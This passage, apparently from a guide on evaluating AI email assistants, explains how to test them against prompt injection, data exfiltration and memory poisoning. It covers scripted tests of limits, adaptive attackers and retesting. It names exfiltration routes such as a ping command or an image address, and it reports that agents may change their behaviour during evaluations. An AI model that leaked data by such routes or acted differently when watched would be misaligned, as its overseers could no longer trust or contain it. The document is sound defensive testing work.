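Every attempt should fail, and a single success disproves the claim. The 3/*n* bound is of little use here because ordinary code usually treats the same request in the same way, so repeating an attempt a thousand times reveals less than trying one new route. The developers of Claude Code and Copilot missed two routes, a ping command and an image address. The tester should list every tool, credential and display through which data could leave, and then ask somebody who didn't build the agent to look for more.

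The test should also include legitimate requests, because a server that refused everything would otherwise pass. Shayoni and colleagues included such requests when they tested their approval check without a model.

The other versions need different scripts. For the assistant that asks for approval, the script changes an attachment after the user has accepted the message. For the scheduled read-only version, the script fills the notes with recognizable text, and the tester checks whether any of it appears in the context of a user's session.

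The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners warn that agents may change their behaviour during evaluations. The scripted test avoids this problem because it does not involve a model. It also stays useful when the developer changes models, because it does not depend on the old model's refusals.

### Attacking what the limits leave open

Some harm is possible within the limits, such as a false summary or a forged invoice that the assistant forwards to the right accountant. To measure this harm, the tester needs the real model and attackers who know how the defence works, see the result of each attempt and revise their text in response. In the July study of attacks on memory, GPT-5.4 would have looked safe if the team had tried only handwritten attacks.

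The scenarios should be new to the developer, who might otherwise have adjusted the prompt or filter to stop those particular attacks. The developer can practise on one set while an outside tester keeps another for the final test. If the developer changes the defence after seeing the second set, the tester needs a new one.

The statement should also give the number of attempts attackers had. Suppose they make 50 attempts in each of 60 scenarios, and only one attempt works in each of six scenarios. Then 0.2% of the 3,000 attempts succeeded, but an attacker with 50 attempts would have succeeded in 10% of the scenarios. The second figure is more relevant to an inbox that accepts mail from anyone. Even if no attempt had worked in 60 independent scenarios, the result would still be consistent with a success rate of up to 5% per scenario for attackers with the same skill and number of attempts.

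An assistant that saves notes needs tests that continue into later sessions, because planted text may not take effect until then. An assistant that asks for approval should be tested with people, in sessions long enough to tire them and with so few bad requests that they don't expect one. Some tests should have no attacker, only a vague request such as clearing out old newsletters.

The six agencies also recommend testing at different levels of autonomy and with different tools, models and access. A tester could do this by giving all four assistants the same hostile emails. The tester would then have to change one thing at a time to learn which change made a difference, because the third and fourth versions, for example, differ in trigger, readable data, recipients and approval.

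### When to test again

After the model or prompt changes, the developer should repeat the attacks on new scenarios, because the old attack rates were measured on a different agent. The scripted test should give the same result, but it takes little effort to rerun. If a hosted model can change without notice, the developer can ask the provider for a version that won't change. Otherwise, the developer should note in the statement that the attack rates may be out of date.

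A new tool, credential or display can open an attack route that the old script doesn't cover, so the developer has to extend the script before repeating the attacks.

Memory is harder to test because it can change every time the assistant saves a note, which is too often to repeat the whole test. The developer can design the limits to hold whatever the notes contain, and test them with notes that an attacker has written. A full retest is then necessary only when the way memory works changes, for example when another agent can write to it or user sessions begin to load it. Saved skills that contain code need more caution because they can act as new tools.

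Shajari tries to reduce this work by recording which evidence depends on which parts of the system, so that a change reopens only the claims it affects. This works only if the record of dependencies is complete, which Shajari didn't test with the prototype. An end date on the whole statement limits how long it can stay in force after a change that nobody recorded.

During a retest, the mail server can withdraw the assistant's permission to send, and the assistant can still draft messages for the user. This is safer than leaving that permission in place until the results arrive.

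Evidence that the agent has broken through a limit calls for a stricter response. NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026) sets out ten voluntary practices, mainly for organisations that train or evaluate highly capable agents. They include validating the agent's monitors, and verifying and strengthening containment before the agent resumes work. If the mail assistant reached an eleventh address, its owner would have to suspend sending, find the route it used, close that route and add it to the script. The assistant could send mail again only after the whole script had been run and nothing had got through.
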